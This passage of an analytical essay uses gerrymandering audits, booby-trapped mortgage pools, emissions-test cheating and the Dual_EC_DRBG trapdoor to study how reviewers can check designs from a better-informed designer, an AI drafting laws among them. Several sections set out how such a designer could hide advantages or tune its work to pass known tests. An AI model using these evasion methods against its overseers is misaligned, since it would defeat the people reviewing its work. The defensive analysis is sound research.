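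Researchers use software to draw thousands or millions of maps that obey the same stated constraints as the adopted one, such as contiguous, compact districts with nearly equal populations. They then score every map using the same past votes. If the adopted map favors one party more than almost all the others do, geography and the stated constraints are poor explanations for that advantage. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (2026) describes such an outlier as evidence that the mapmaker may have had other aims.

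The leading program, ReCom, starts from one map and changes it repeatedly. At each step, it merges two neighboring districts and links all the small areas inside them into a random tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. Then it looks for a link it can cut to form two new districts of about equal population. After many steps, the map may look nothing like the original.

The weakness of this method is that researchers usually can't prove how long the program has to run before its maps are a fair sample of all possible maps. Requiring only roughly equal populations would allow something like 10^10000 maps of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts. After about a trillion small changes to the real map, several districts were still close to where they had started.

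*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) describes a test that works without a fair sample of the lawful maps. An analyst starts from the adopted map, makes a fixed number of random lawful changes and scores every map along the way. If the adopted map had been picked at random from the lawful maps, the probability that it would be among the most extreme fraction ε of the scored maps would be at most √(2ε). For the most extreme millionth, this bound is about 0.14%.

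The proof depends on the walk being reversible, meaning that any sequence of maps is as likely to occur backward as forward. Let ρ be the probability that a randomly chosen starting map is the single worst on a walk of *k* steps. For a map at any position on such a walk, the steps before it and the steps after it are like two separate walks that both start from that map, and neither is longer than *k*. The probability that the map is the worst in both directions is therefore at least ρ². The walk has *k* + 1 positions, and only one can hold the single worst map, so (*k* + 1)ρ² can't be more than 1, and ρ can't be more than 1/√(*k* + 1). On a walk of a trillion steps, this limit is about one in a million.

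Chikina and colleagues applied the test to Pennsylvania, where Republican candidates won 13 of 18 seats in 2012 with 48.8% of the vote, while Democrats received 50.2%. Each step of the walk moved one precinct across a district boundary if the result was still a valid map. One of the scores measured how unevenly the map distributed Democratic voters, since packing a party's voters into a few districts wastes their votes. By this score, the real map was the worst of more than a trillion maps in one run. The probability of such results if the map had been chosen at random ranged from about 1 in 4,000 to less than 1 in a million, depending on the constraints and the score. Pennsylvania's supreme court struck the map down in 2018.

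A tiny probability rules out a random choice from that set of maps, but the mapmakers may still have had an innocent reason for choosing an unusual one. Pennsylvania's map, for example, split fewer rural counties than the computer-drawn map that the researchers showed beside it. If a state wants to keep counties whole, the analyst should add that as a constraint and run the test again. The method also can't be used to estimate how many seats each party would win on a typical map, because the walk never produces a fair sample.

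### What American courts do with the evidence

Federal courts don't use this test in purely partisan cases, because the Supreme Court left those disputes to the political process in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). The evidence still matters under state law. Gold (2026) notes in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* that states including Utah and Michigan have banned partisan gerrymandering, and that experts have converged on testing maps by comparing them with computer-drawn ones. Colorado's redistricting commission hired mathematicians to run such comparisons while drawing its legislative districts, and later used the results to defend the districts before the state supreme court. But a recent lawsuit over New Hampshire's state senate districts included no such analysis, according to *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025).

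Federal law separately restricts racial discrimination in drawing districts. Computer-drawn maps can help detect it when race and party overlap. The mathematician Moon Duchin compared one state's plan only with alternatives that gave Republicans a similar advantage, and found that its racial effects were still an outlier. That makes it harder for the mapmaker to claim that the plan was only about party.

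In April 2026 the US Supreme Court made claims under the Voting Rights Act much harder to prove. Its 6–3 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* requires challengers to control for party when they show that voters divide along racial lines, and sets stricter conditions for the sample maps they submit. Morris (2026), in *The simple statistical error Republican Supreme Court justices used to gut the VRA*, objects that party in the United States depends largely on race, so controlling for party also removes much of the effect of race. Homeland Security Newswire's *Another Look at Gerrymandering* describes the decision more neutrally, as a modification of the existing test. The choice of what to hold constant can determine whether an analysis finds discrimination.

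Evidence about the mapmakers' purpose has held up better, at least in Alabama. Nearly 26% of the state's residents are Black, but a 2023 map gave them a realistic chance of electing their preferred candidate in only one of seven districts. A three-judge federal panel heard 51 witnesses over 11 days, reviewed nearly 800 exhibits and concluded that the legislature had deliberately broken the law. *The Last Firewall*, a commentary critical of the Supreme Court, reports that the panel blocked the map again in May 2026, after *Callais*, under the constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

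Purpose can also be a defense. In a federal case about Texas's new congressional districts, the mapmaker Adam Kincaid testified that he had access to racial data but used only voting data to draw districts that favored Republicans. MS NOW's *In Texas gerrymander testimony, mapmaker seeks distance from DOJ letter* criticizes the law for allowing this defense. A designer who knows which motives a court will accept has a reason to keep records that show only those motives.

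### How a better forecaster could pass

Comparing a district map with computer-drawn maps requires a known set of alternatives, a score, and a way to predict how people will vote. A designer that forecasts better than its reviewers could exploit all three.

The prediction is the easiest part of the test to exploit, because analysts usually score maps with votes from past elections. District 29, on the edge of Santiago, had about 334,000 inhabitants in 1988 and 713,000 in 2002. Suppose a designer had foreseen this growth and drawn another district of 334,000 people in a place where the population would stay the same. The two districts would have looked equal when the law passed, but by 2002 a resident of the growing one would have had less than half as much representation as a resident of the other. A designer could do the same with party support if it knew which suburbs would change sides.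 A huge number of maps look ordinary on past votes, so it could choose the one that would serve it best later.

Regular redrawing limits how long such a choice can benefit the designers. Chile's law had no procedure for updating the districts, and Navia and Rojas found that district populations became more unequal between 1988 and 2002. The original tilt toward the right had still disappeared by the elections of 1999 and 2001, because populous districts no longer voted more heavily for the center-left. The designers had drawn the map for the voters of 1988 and could not predict where people would move or how they would vote a decade later.

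Partisan-fairness scores can also miss racial gerrymanders. Michigan chooses its redistricting commissioners partly by lot and excludes political insiders. *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (Bagenstos, 2026) reports that the commission's first maps did exceptionally well on partisan fairness, but a federal court threw out several Detroit-area districts as racial gerrymanders. The commission's voting-rights experts had wrongly told it to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%, and it followed their advice despite its own doubts and the loud objections of Detroit residents. Bagenstos, who helped draft the amendment that created the commission, notes that the amendment carefully constrained politicians but put no similar limits on experts.

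A designer could also exploit the software. Gold proved that ReCom would take exponentially long to make a single change to some maps. If an auditor started the comparison from such a map, the program would keep returning the same map, and nothing would look unusual. This would be difficult to get away with in practice, because Gold's districts have long, thin tendrils that a compactness rule might forbid, and an auditor could notice that the program was stuck or start from a different map. A more practical approach is to run the auditor's test, discard the maps that fail and submit one that passes. Colorado's commission used the test openly to improve its work, but a dishonest designer could use it just as easily to learn what reviewers would overlook.

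The biggest difficulty in judging whole institutions is choosing the set of alternatives. Reviewers running this kind of test on Chile's districts would have compared the adopted map with other maps of 60 two-seat districts. On the plebiscite votes, the adopted map and the three maps in the planning documents all gave the right between 58 and 60 seats. All four maps came from the same government, and neutral ones might have given the right somewhat fewer seats. But most of the right's advantage came from the two-seat rule, which every map in the comparison would have shared. To detect the rule's effect, reviewers would have had to compare electoral systems, and nobody has a list of all reasonable electoral systems to sample from at random, let alone a list of all reasonable constitutions.

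Reviewers could still borrow the idea of making small changes. A constitution contains many numbers, such as the length of a term, the majority needed for an amendment and the number of seats in a district. Reviewers can change one number at a time and see who gains. Suppose the vote splits 57 to 43 in every district, and seats are allocated by the formula on which the Chilean rule was based. The right then wins no seats in one-seat districts, half the seats in two-seat districts and a third in three-seat districts. The choice of two clearly favours whoever comes second. Reviewers could have done this sum easily in 1989, and everyone knew from the plebiscite who would come second. If the designer alone could foresee that, reviewers could do the same sum and still not know whom the rule would help.

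## Financial products whose flaws buyers cannot compute

Chile's opposition could work out what the two-seat rule would do because the calculation was short and the plebiscite had supplied the numbers. Computer scientists have since described a case involving the pooled mortgage debt that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. In this case, reviewers have all the numbers and know which calculation to do, but probably could not finish it on any computer.

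### Lemons and pools

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof illustrated the underlying problem with used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to buyers, one car in five is a worthless "lemon", and only the sellers know which. Buyers will pay at most $800, so the owner of a working car will sell only if they value it at $800 or less. The $200 gap between the car's value to a buyer and that price is the lemon cost. If no owner is willing to bear it, only lemons are left for sale.

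Banks have the same problem when they sell loans, because they know more about the borrowers than the buyers do. Pooling the loans helps. The 2011 magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives the example of a pool of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million that the pool pays and keeps the rest, so the bank takes the first losses. Products built this way are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose buyers think that 10% of borrowers will default and the true rate is 15%. If the defaults are independent, the whole pool will pay $5 million less on average than the buyers expect, but their share will pay only about $150,000 less. They can therefore offer a good price without knowing the default rate exactly. In 2005 the economist Peter DeMarzo proved that, in a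 model of this kind, the lemon cost shrinks toward zero as the pool grows.

### A pattern in plain view

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2010) models a bank that sells thousands of pools of loans, where DeMarzo's bank sold one. The bank sorts loans into classes, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores, and fills each pool with loans from many classes. The bank knows which classes are bad. Buyers can see what is in every pool, but they know only roughly how many bad classes to expect.

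A small version has eight classes of loans, A to H, and six pools of four loans each. Loans from classes A, B and C always default, and the others default half the time. A pool pays a fixed sum unless all four of its loans default.

| Pool | Even mix | Rigged mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D E | A B C D |
| 2 | A C F G | A B C E |
| 3 | B C D H | A B C F |
| 4 | A D E F | D E G H |
| 5 | B E G H | D F G H |
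| 6 | C F G H | E F G H |

Every class appears three times in both mixes, so a simple count shows nothing odd. But a pool fails half the time if it has three bad loans and an eighth of the time if it has one. The bank should expect about 1.1 failed pools in the even mix and 1.7 in the rigged one.

A graph of the same table has eight dots for the classes on one side, six dots for the pools on the other, and a line for each loan. Both mixes have 24 lines. In the rigged mix, nine of them connect each of classes A, B and C to each of pools 1, 2 and 3. Computer scientists call such a densely connected group of dots a dense subgraph, and Arora and colleagues call it a booby trap when the bank puts it there on purpose.

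A buyer who didn't know which classes were bad could still find this trap by checking all 56 sets of three classes. If 40 of 1,000 classes were bad, the same check would cover more than 10^71 sets of 40.

The trap is also harder to see in large pools, because it takes a smaller share of bad loans. Suppose a pool holds 400 loans that each default half the time, and pays unless more than 230 default. The number of defaults will average 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so the pool fails about 0.1% of the time. If the bank replaces 60 of the loans, or 15%, with ones that are certain to default, the average rises to 230 and the pool fails about half the time. In a pool of 40,000 loans with the same safety margin of three standard deviations, 600 bad loans would be enough, or 1.5% of the total. The number needed grows only with the square root of the pool's size.

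Buyers can use cleverer methods than checking every set. They can look for pairs of pools that share too many classes, count small loops in the graph, or use semidefinite programming to estimate how dense the graph's densest part could be. Arora and colleagues worked out how large a trap each method would detect and chose traps that all of them would miss.

A bank with a list of the bad classes and some random numbers can easily plant the flaw, even if it is no better at computing than its buyers. A reviewer could be cleverer than the designer in every respect and still fail to find it.

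### What the buyers lose

Suppose there are *N* classes, of which buyers expect *n* to be bad, and *M* pools of *D* loans each. Arora and colleagues measure the lemon cost as how much less the products would pay on average with 2*n* bad classes, placed as harmfully as the buyers' checks allow, than with none. The unit is the full payment from one good class.

A buyer with unlimited computing power can search for every possible trap and refuse any set of pools that contains one, because pools filled at random almost never do. A realistic buyer is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The table shows the lemon cost for each buyer, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, with numbers for 4,000 classes and 1,000 pools of 400 loans.

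| Product | Unlimited computing | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | *n* | *n* |
| Pools that pay all or nothing | *nN*/(*M*√*D*) = 0.2*n* | *n*√(*N*/*M*) = 2*n* |
| Pools where the bank takes the first losses | *nN*/(*MD*) = 0.01*n* | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) = 0.1*n* |

If a pool pays all or nothing, a realistic buyer would have been better off without pooling. If the bank takes the first losses, pooling still helps, but much less than it should. The gap between a realistic buyer and one with unlimited computing power is widest for products built out of other pools. When both layers pay all or nothing, the buyer with unlimited computing power loses almost nothing to bad classes, while the realistic buyer can lose nearly the product's whole value.

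Honest banks lose money too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will assume there is one and lower their offers. Arora and colleagues give an example in which a bank values a dollar of loans at 90 cents because it would rather have cash, and a tenth of its loan classes are bad. Information problems cost this bank 6.2% of the portfolio's full value if it sells the loans directly and 1% if it can sell them as a single pool. If it sells many pools, it loses 2.3% when buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% when they don't. Selling nothing would cost the bank 9%.

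The honest bank has no obvious way to prove that it hasn't set a trap. A trap is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it, because anyone can count the lines, but computer scientists know of no short proof that a graph contains no trap. An AI that offered a large, intricate and fair set of rules could likewise have no obvious way to prove that they were fair.

### After the losses

In the simple model, buyers can catch the bank once the loans have paid or defaulted. Every loan in a bad class has defaulted by then, which almost never happens in a good class with many loans, so buyers can identify the bad classes and count how often they appear in each pool.

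The bank can make this harder by using classes that are worse only on average. Suppose default rates are spread evenly between 20% and 80% in good classes and between 50% and 80% in bad ones. The averages are then 50% and 65%, a large enough difference to make the rigged pools fail. But half of the good classes also have default rates above 50%, and their results look just like those of the bad classes. The bank must also set the limits tightly enough that many ordinary pools fail, since otherwise the failed pools would reveal the trap.

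For a slightly different way of filling the pools, Arora and colleagues proved that if the trap is hard to find before the results are known, it is still hard to find afterward. With this method, buyers could tell that the pools were not purely random, but they couldn't find the pools and classes involved. In the 2011 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues also claim that, for suitable choices of the numbers, buyers could not prove that tampering had caused their losses, but the detailed theorem doesn't establish that much.

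A memo listing the bad classes would solve the buyers' problem, because they would only have to count those classes in each pool. Chile's planning documents were useful in a similar way. Arora and colleagues also consider a contract that fines the bank if anyone finds a trap. But a bank that has to fill pools under many practical constraints could create a dense patch by accident, and a buyer who found it could collect the fine.

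Nobody has shown that a bank hid a trap of this kind before 2008, and Arora and colleagues note that historical data might not reveal one. Banks may not have needed such a trap, because rating agencies mostly ran simple simulations that would not have tested for the pattern. In 2010, American regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a product help choose the mortgages in it. The buyers didn't know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, which Goldman could have disclosed but which they could not have learned with a faster computer. They lost almost $1 billion within months.

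### How far the hardness is proved

Arora and colleagues proved that randomly filled pools almost never contain a trap, that an exhaustive search would find any trap, and that a planted trap raises the lemon cost as described. They assumed that no polynomial-time method can tell randomly filled pools from pools with a trap of the right size planted at random. They made this assumption almost as strong as the known algorithms allowed. If someone finds a better algorithm, only smaller traps will escape it, and buyers will lose less.

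The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, the unproved belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP could be true because a few contrived cases are hard, but the bank needs randomly made cases to be hard. Keith Irwin, a reader of CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, raised a more practical objection. He pointed out that the researchers had not calculated how long the search would take for products on the market, and that an approximate price might be good enough. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, agreed that they had not studied real products closely, but argued that if pricing is infeasible in a simple model, real-world complications should only make it harder. His argument is reasonable for markets with thousands of pools, but a buyer looking at a dozen can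 search them all.

Several related beliefs about what computers can't do have recently proved wrong. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis held that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. In November, Fischer (2026) refuted another belief about how quickly a computer can find certain tightly linked groups, in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, and credited AI with almost all the work.

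These results made slow algorithms faster without making an infeasible problem feasible. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) gives the new running time for 3SAT with *n* variables as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), ignoring smaller factors. This grows more slowly than an exponential but far faster than any fixed power of *n*. Proofs of hardness are also advancing. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November. That proof does not settle P ≠ NP, and even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish what the bank needs.

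The closest well-studied problem is planted clique, in which someone hides a group of dots that are all linked to each other in a random graph. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) states that no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects a group much smaller than the square root of the number of dots. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) says this barrier remains after decades of effort, and notes that researchers have used planted clique to argue that some planted dense subgraphs are also hard to detect.

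This support does not fully extend to the bank's two-sided graph. Barak and others proposed a similar assumption about two-sided graphs for encryption, which Ghosal and colleagues discuss. Other researchers have proved that one broad family of algorithms can't break it, but nobody has derived it from planted clique. Arora and colleagues use a variant with larger planted patches. A related result has already needed repair. Pasin Manurangsi had shown that even approximating the densest patch in a graph is hard in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a new version from 27 October that relies on a replacement called Almost-ETH.

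The bank's assumption therefore still stood in November 2026, but it rests partly on people's failure to find a fast algorithm. That failure is weaker evidence now that AI has overturned similar beliefs within weeks. Finding such an algorithm would favor reviewers. They could even use an untrusted AI to search for traps, because they could check any trap it reported by counting lines. They could rely much less on a report that there was no trap.

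### Prescribing the graph

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman 2019, first published in 2011) describes a way to protect buyers without any search. Someone other than the bank chooses the graph, leaving blank places for the classes. The bank can fill them however it likes, and buyers only have to confirm that it used the right graph. A regulator could require this, or a bank could do it voluntarily to attract buyers.

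Suppose a regulator had prescribed the even mix in the small example. The bank could do the most harm by putting its three bad classes in the places marked A, D and E, which appear together in two pools. About 1.4 pools would then fail on average, compared with 1.7 in the rigged mix.

Large graphs can do much better. Zuckerman uses expanders, graphs in which every small set of classes reaches many different pools. Suppose each class appears in 20 pools, and the graph guarantees that any 10 classes reach at least 180 different pools. Ten bad classes have 200 lines. At least 180 of those lines go to different pools, which leaves at most 20 that can give a pool a second bad loan. At least 160 pools therefore contain exactly one bad loan, wherever the bank puts its bad classes.

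The seller can then gain little by moving bad classes around, because most of the affected pools look the same under any arrangement. If each class appears in *d* pools and any small set of *s* classes reaches at least (*d* − Δ)*s* of them, rearranging the bad classes can change the total value of what buyers hold by at most 2Δ/*d* of the most those classes could cost the pools. In the example, *d* is 20 and Δ is 2, so the limit is a fifth. There are explicit constructions in which this fraction shrinks toward zero as the graph grows. The proof also holds when loans rise and fall together with the economy or the housing market.

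This works because mathematicians can build particular graphs that are proven to have no dense patches, even though buyers can't generally test a graph for them. Zuckerman finds some simpler schemes weaker. If the bank had to shuffle its loans with a code computed from the current time, it could try different times, or rename its classes, until it got a mix it liked. Using the digits of pi would leave it less choice, but nobody has proved that they produce a fair mix.

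Prescribing the graph stops the bank from placing bad loans cleverly, but it doesn't improve the loans. If every class is bad, placement makes no difference and the buyers still own worthless debt. The method also requires each class to appear in fairly few pools, and Zuckerman left products built from other pools for later work.

Arora and colleagues suggest changing the payoff formula instead, though they don't construct a new one. The bank can use a faint trap because the payoffs of its pools depend on a simple count of defaults, which a small number of bad loans can shift. If only a large number could shift the payoffs, the trap would have to be dense enough for existing methods to find.

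### Hiding the test from the designer

Sometimes reviewers can't prescribe a product's form and have to test what the seller brings them. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) starts with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted more on the road. The German test lasted 20 minutes, and some Fiat engines reportedly turned off their emissions controls after 22.

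Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that if a product must handle infinitely many situations, then for any fixed test, a seller who knows the test can build a product that gives the right answer in every tested case and the wrong answer everywhere else. A mapmaker who discards every map that fails the auditor's test uses a milder form of the same trick.

The simplest defense is to write a new test after the seller has submitted the product, but this is expensive. Another is to test everyone at once and then retire the questions. The College Board needed only seven forms of its SAT exam for 1.8 million students in 2017. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose a third method that lets reviewers reuse a test. It relies on secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several computers calculate a score together without any of them holding all the data. The seller never sees the test,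 the reviewer never sees the inside of the product, and both learn the result.

Results can also reveal the test cases, because a seller could submit thousands of slightly different products and see which ones pass. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore add random noise to each score and announce only a pass or a fail. They prove that *n* test cases can then test roughly *n*² products, apart from logarithmic factors, even if sellers adapt each product to earlier results. Products close to the pass mark may get the wrong result because of the noise.

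They also timed the cryptography on a related task, in which a lender's model assessed a borrower without either side revealing its data. The model had 32 decision trees and used 48 facts about the borrower. Three servers finished in 15.4 seconds, and the data stays private as long as at most one server is corrupt. The trial left out the added noise and nobody tried to cheat, so it shows the method is fast enough but not that it would catch a determined seller.

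Reviewers of a proposed law could copy the idea without any cryptography by having the AI commit to a final text, then drawing scenarios at random and simulating who gains power in each. This would work against an AI that had tuned its rules to a known list of scenarios, but less well against one that foresaw an unusual event and wrote rules to exploit it. If the rules favor the AI in only one scenario in a thousand, a test with 100 random scenarios will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

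### From loans to laws

Unlike legislators, the buyers in these models have an agreed formula for what they are buying. Everyone knows how much a pool pays after a given number of defaults. People disagree about what a constitution should achieve, and even those who agree may not know how to measure an agency's independence or a court's power. Without a formula, legislators can't say exactly what pattern they are looking for or prove that a prescribed form excludes it.

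Legislators can still borrow Zuckerman's approach for parts of a design. Suppose an AI proposes 200 regulatory boards whose members come from 50 existing organizations, and it knows which organizations will come to depend on it. Legislators could set the pattern of seats themselves and draw lots to decide which organization goes where. The AI then couldn't choose where the dependent organizations sit, and legislators wouldn't need to know which ones they were.

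But some boards matter more than others, while pools are interchangeable. Zuckerman's limit applies to the total damage across all pools, so it allows a few of them to be very bad. In the example with 10 bad classes, the limit would still allow one pool to contain all 10. An investor with hundreds of pools can tolerate one that bad, but a country could not tolerate a similar failure in the board that approves constitutional amendments. It would need separate protection for the few bodies that control the rest.

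Legislators can also refuse complexity. The bank's trick needs many classes and pools, and a short constitution has little room to hide a pattern that nobody could find by searching. Tax codes, procurement systems and large budgets have much more room, and their effects can be hard to calculate even when the designer is honest. In *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, Hemenway and Khanna (2018) studied banks that own shares in one another and lose extra value if they fall below a threshold. They proved that finding the largest number of banks that a given fall in asset prices could bring down is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that worked on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems believed to have none. The problem is this hard even though the regulator in their model knows every shareholding and nobody is hiding anything.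 The result concerns the worst networks, so a regulator might do well on ordinary ones, or could limit how banks invest in each other to prevent the hard cases.

The forecasting gap remains even when rules are short, because a single number can matter as much as Chile's two seats per district did. Reviewers who insist on simple rules would still need to ask why the designer chose the numbers in them.

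## Encryption standards with unexplained constants

An encryption method scrambles messages with a secret key, but it usually also contains fixed, public numbers that are the same for every user. Cryptographers have been asking designers to explain these numbers for about fifty years. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption methods for civilian agencies, and companies around the world use them too. Federal law requires NIST to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which employs more cryptographers than anyone else. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it benefits when other people's encryption has a weakness that only the NSA knows about. NIST therefore had to review proposals from a designer that knew more about cryptography than it did and had a reason to hide weaknesses in its designs.

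### The tables in DES

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM developed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES mixes a message with the key in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the whole method, including the tables, but not the reasons for the numbers in them.

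Many outsiders suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let someone who knew of it read the messages. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally explained that IBM had chosen the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack its team knew by 1974 but academic researchers worked out only in the late 1980s.

In this attack, the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and studies how the difference changes from round to round. The same key is mixed into both messages just before they enter a table, so it cancels out of the difference between them. If the tables tend to turn one difference into another, the attacker can follow a likely pattern through the cipher and deduce parts of the key. IBM's tables make every such pattern improbable. The pattern that the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir used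 holds for two rounds about once in 234 attempts. It has to hold for twelve, which happens about once in 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, attempts, so the attacker would need to get roughly that many messages of their choice encrypted with the victim's key.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM didn't explain the tables, because doing so would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. An honest designer can therefore have a good reason for refusing to explain a constant. Coppersmith isn't neutral, since he helped design the tables, but the evidence doesn't depend on his account. Outsiders had worked out several of the criteria from the tables by 1976, and Biham and Shamir were trying to break DES when they measured its resistance to the attack.

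The more serious weakness of DES was the length of its key, which anyone could see. The key had 56 bits, while the IBM cipher DES was developed from had used 128. Every bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, and by the mid-1990s trying all 7.2 × 10^16 of them had become practical. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who contributed to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), knew of no technical justification for the final cut to 56 bits, which the NSA had advocated. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another contributor, noted that the shorter key had made DES easier to build into the hardware of the time. Critics rightly objected to the key length from the start, though they couldn't judge the tables without knowing about the attack.

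### Two constants from the NSA

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with random-number generators. In 2006 NIST issued a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was at least a hundred times slower than the others. It used elliptic curves, which also underlie much of the encryption on the web, and its definition included two public constants. Whoever chose these constants could know a secret relation between them and use it to predict the generator's output. No one else could have told such constants from ones chosen at random.

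The NSA had first proposed the generator to a banking-industry standards committee, and some people involved saw the danger early. When NIST staff asked in October 2004 where the constants came from, the company Cygnacom replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it. In January 2005, two employees of the cryptography company Certicom applied for a patent describing how the constants could serve as a wiretapping key and how to prevent this. According to Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the application spent more than two years in NSA review, and the committee gave no public notice of the problem.

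At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the generator's designer could have planted a trapdoor, but not that it had done so. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, pointed out that perhaps nobody knew the secret relation. He couldn't see why the NSA would plant such an obvious trapdoor, but he still advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. His advice was a better guide than any guess about the NSA's motives, because an obvious trapdoor can work well if reviewers assume that no competent designer would plant one. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the relation and therefore had no plans to withdraw the generator.

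In September 2013, news organizations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. NIST quickly told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and Ron Rivest of MIT, another of the outside experts, was almost certain. The NSA's research director later called the agency's continued support for the generator "regrettable" but did not admit to a trapdoor.

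By then, more than 50 cryptographic products that had passed NIST's testing program included the generator. The security company RSA had made it the default in a popular software library in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. Reuters reported that RSA had accepted $10 million to do so. RSA denied this in terms that Cryptography Engineering described as unclear.

### Why NIST let it through

NIST had known since 2005 that the NSA could have a trapdoor in Dual EC DRBG. In a presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, John Kelsey of NIST recalls that when the committee discussed the danger, it "didn't seem like a real threat." In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) blames NIST's reliance on the NSA, a committee that brushed off outside criticism, a wish to accommodate products that already used the generator, and poor records.

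NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, so its staff concentrated on the generators they understood. The NSA told them it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way. Lipner said this may be literally true. It would be true even if the NSA had kept the secret relation, because such a process would also protect a trapdoor.

Another warning came in 2006, when researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. That alone should have disqualified it, but the NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST agreed. Fixing the bias would also have made a trapdoor impractical to use, although Felten says people discovered this only later.

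The committee responded to the worry about the constants by letting companies generate their own in a verifiably random way. But the standard advised companies to use the NSA's constants, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's tests. As far as NIST knew, nobody ever used the alternative. The amendment formally met the critics' objection but kept the NSA's constants as the default, as the NSA wanted. The NSA defended its constants as a way to protect existing investments. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 panel, called this argument very weak, because two machines can communicate even if their random-number generators differ.

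NIST staff told the panel that they had asked whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. Answering the first question meant judging the NSA's honesty, and they had little to go on except a long working relationship. The committee already knew from the mathematics that a trapdoor was possible. NIST would also have lost very little by rejecting the generator, since the standard contained three faster ones. If a trapdoor would do 1,000 times as much harm as a fourth generator would do good, NIST should have rejected it if it thought the chance of a trapdoor was above about 0.1%.

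The panel could establish only part of what happened. It worked mainly from NIST's summaries and presentations, and the NSA sent nobody to its main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but couldn't tell whether it had also been complicit, and he doubted that any pressure from the NSA would have left traces in documents. NIST, the reviewer, had kept poor records, which made it much harder to audit the NSA, the designer.

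NIST (2015) promised to publish comments on its drafts, including comments from the NSA, and to revise its agreement with the NSA. It also put another $6 million into cryptography and related work. NIST had sometimes listed NSA coauthors only in the acknowledgments, and it now planned to name them as authors. Kelsey thought such changes might help but were mostly not enough unless NIST also gained expertise and changed its culture. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, which would still be much smaller than the NSA's.

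With open competitions, NIST has less need to catch up with the NSA. NIST had already used them to choose AES, the cipher that replaced DES, and a newer hash function (a kind of scrambling formula). The panel praised both. Rival designers have the skill and motive to find flaws in each other's entries, so NIST doesn't need to be more skilled than any of them.

### The cost of refusing

If reviewers in 1977 had rejected every design that could contain a trapdoor, they would have rejected the DES tables. They might have preferred the tables from IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, which the NSA had not influenced. According to Lipner, using those tables would have made DES significantly weaker against anyone who knew about differential cryptanalysis.

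NIST, or its predecessor, trusted the NSA in both cases and was right about the tables but wrong about the generator. Outside critics were suspicious both times, so neither trust nor suspicion distinguished the good numbers from the bad ones.

However, reviewers could have noticed a difference between the two standards without knowing any secret mathematics. The entries in the DES tables had to meet demanding conditions, so choosing them took expertise. Random constants would have worked just as well in Dual_EC_DRBG, and a designer has little honest reason to insist on its own values when almost any would do.

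### Choosing among many acceptable options

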